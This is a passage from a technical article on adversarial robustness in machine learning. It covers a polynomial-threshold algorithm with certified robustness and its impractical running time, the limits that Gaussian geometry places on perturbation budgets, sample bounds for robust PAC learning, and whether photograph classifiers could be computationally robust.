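where opt is the lowest clean error of any classifier that meets the condition. This holds for attackers with unlimited computing power, and the classifier has no secret.

Checking every possible change to an input would be too slow, since finding the highest value of a polynomial within a given distance is NP-hard in the worst case. The algorithm instead learns a polynomial Q(x, a) with an extra variable a that stands for distance. Q(x, 0) should approximate the label, 0 or 1. The algorithm also requires Q to change at least as fast when a increases as when x moves in any direction:

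‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

If this holds everywhere, then moving x by a distance of at most r cannot raise Q by more than increasing a by r would. The same is true in the other direction, so for every change z of length at most r,

Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(x + z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r).

The algorithm keeps the average gap between the two outer values at O(Kr). It then picks a random threshold between 0 and 1 and outputs label 1 wherever Q(x, 0) reaches the threshold. An attacker can change the label only if the threshold falls inside the gap, which happens with probability O(Kr) on average. The full proof also accounts for the algorithm being able to enforce the inequality only approximately.

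The running time is about d^(1/r²), ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit and r = 0.1, this is 784^100, or about 10^289 steps. Known lower bounds suggest that a large class of learning algorithms could not do much better, even without the robustness requirement. The attacker's chance of success is also not negligible, and halving the O(Kr) term requires halving the budget r, which quadruples the exponent.

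The budgets are small too. If a classifier gives each of two labels to half of all Gaussian inputs, then by a standard inequality at least 95% of inputs are within distance 2 of an input with the other label. This holds for any d and any learning algorithm. By comparison, the typical input has length √d, which is 28 for the handwritten digit.

Photographs are not Gaussian, because neighboring pixels are related. Lange and colleagues extend the theorem to a broader family of distributions, assuming an unproved claim about polynomials, but this family does not obviously include photographs. They also describe another 2026 method that repairs a given classifier without any assumption about the data, but it reduces the guaranteed distance by a factor of about √d, which is 388 for a typical ImageNet input.

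### Whether natural tasks might still allow computational robustness

None of these results rules out a computationally robust classifier for photographs. The theorems about random networks do not cover trained networks, Kaneko's theorem is about rules that enter through labels, and the polynomial-time attack of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody requires independent inputs.

A shortage of training data is not a general obstacle either. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that a learner needs no more examples to be robust than to be accurate, up to a constant factor. Suppose that some classifier in a given class correctly labels every permitted alteration of every input. To get an error under attack of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, a learner then needs a number of examples proportional to

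(v + log(1/δ))/ε,

where v is the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of its complexity. This holds for any set of permitted alterations. The learner trains classifiers on random subsets of the data, each time minimizing the error under the worst permitted alterations, and takes a vote. But the theorem counts only examples. The exact version of the vote uses all 2^m subsets of m examples, and each round of training may itself be a hard problem. Degwekar and colleagues' artificial tasks show that efficient robust learning can be impossible even when a robust classifier exists.

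People label slightly altered photographs correctly almost every time, which suggests that a fairly efficient robust procedure exists. If researchers found one that left no adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, its robustness would not depend on a hardness assumption.

The converse proved by Garg and colleagues does not make computational robustness implausible, because most cryptographers already believe in the kind of hardness it implies. Nobody knows whether current networks have any computational robustness. Attacks on the best CIFAR-10 network fail on about three quarters of test pictures. Some of those pictures may have no adversarial example within the budget, while others may have one that no known attack finds. An exact search could tell the two cases apart, but it is far too slow for large networks. Even if it found many examples that known attacks miss, a defender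 would still need a reduction to show that better attacks could not find them.
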